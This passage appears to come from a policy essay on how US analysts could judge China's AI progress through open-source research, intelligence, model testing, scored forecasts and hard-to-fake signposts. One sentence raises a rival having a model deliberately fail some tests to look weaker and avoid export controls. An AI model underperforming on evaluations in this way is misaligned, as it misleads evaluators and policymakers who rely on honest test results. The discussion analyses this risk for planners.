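Open-source research is the cheapest way to learn more about China, and other researchers can check it. Researchers used it to find the missile silos. It is also the best way to improve the debate over whether China is pursuing AGI, because many of the relevant plans and speeches are public but few Americans read them in Chinese. Its main limit is access to sources, which China has been reducing.

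Spies can find out things that aren't in open sources, such as how many foreign memory chips Huawei has left or whether a Chinese company is holding back a stronger model. Either could change the choice in the regret table. But officials usually can't publish the evidence, so outsiders can't challenge a mistake.

Testing centres can already evaluate Chinese models without Beijing's help because Chinese companies release the weights. If the companies stop releasing them, that could end, and agreed testing procedures would become more valuable. Each government could run these procedures without showing the other its secret test questions.

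If forecasters published probabilities, it would be easier to see whose judgement to trust. An agency could, for example, publish its probability that a Chinese model will come within three months of the frontier by the end of 2027, and score that forecast afterwards, as forecasting tournaments do. Such scores would be less useful for judging its forecasts about 2040.

A rival can exploit any of these methods. China could make its AI look stronger to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless, much as Khrushchev boasted about missiles he didn't have. It could also make its AI look weaker to avoid new controls, for example by having a model deliberately fail some tests. Openness also has risks. A country that reveals where its data centres are makes them easier to sabotage, and two rivals who learn that they are equally advanced may both take fewer precautions.

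Evidence about a rival is worth less the more easily the rival could fake it. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is racing, and China then opens its data centres to inspectors. If a China that wasn't racing would do this 80 percent of the time and a racing China only 20 percent, the chance that it is racing falls to 20 percent. But if a racing China could hide its most important site and open the rest, it might do so 70 percent of the time. The chance that it is racing would then fall only from 50 to 47 percent.

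The best signposts are things like large power connections, purchases of chipmaking machines and the number of customers a Chinese company can serve, which are much harder to fake than speeches and announced prototypes. A planner could, for instance, decide in advance to treat it as likely that China is racing to win in AI if satellites found several new data centres far larger than commercial demand could explain, and not to change that estimate after another speech.
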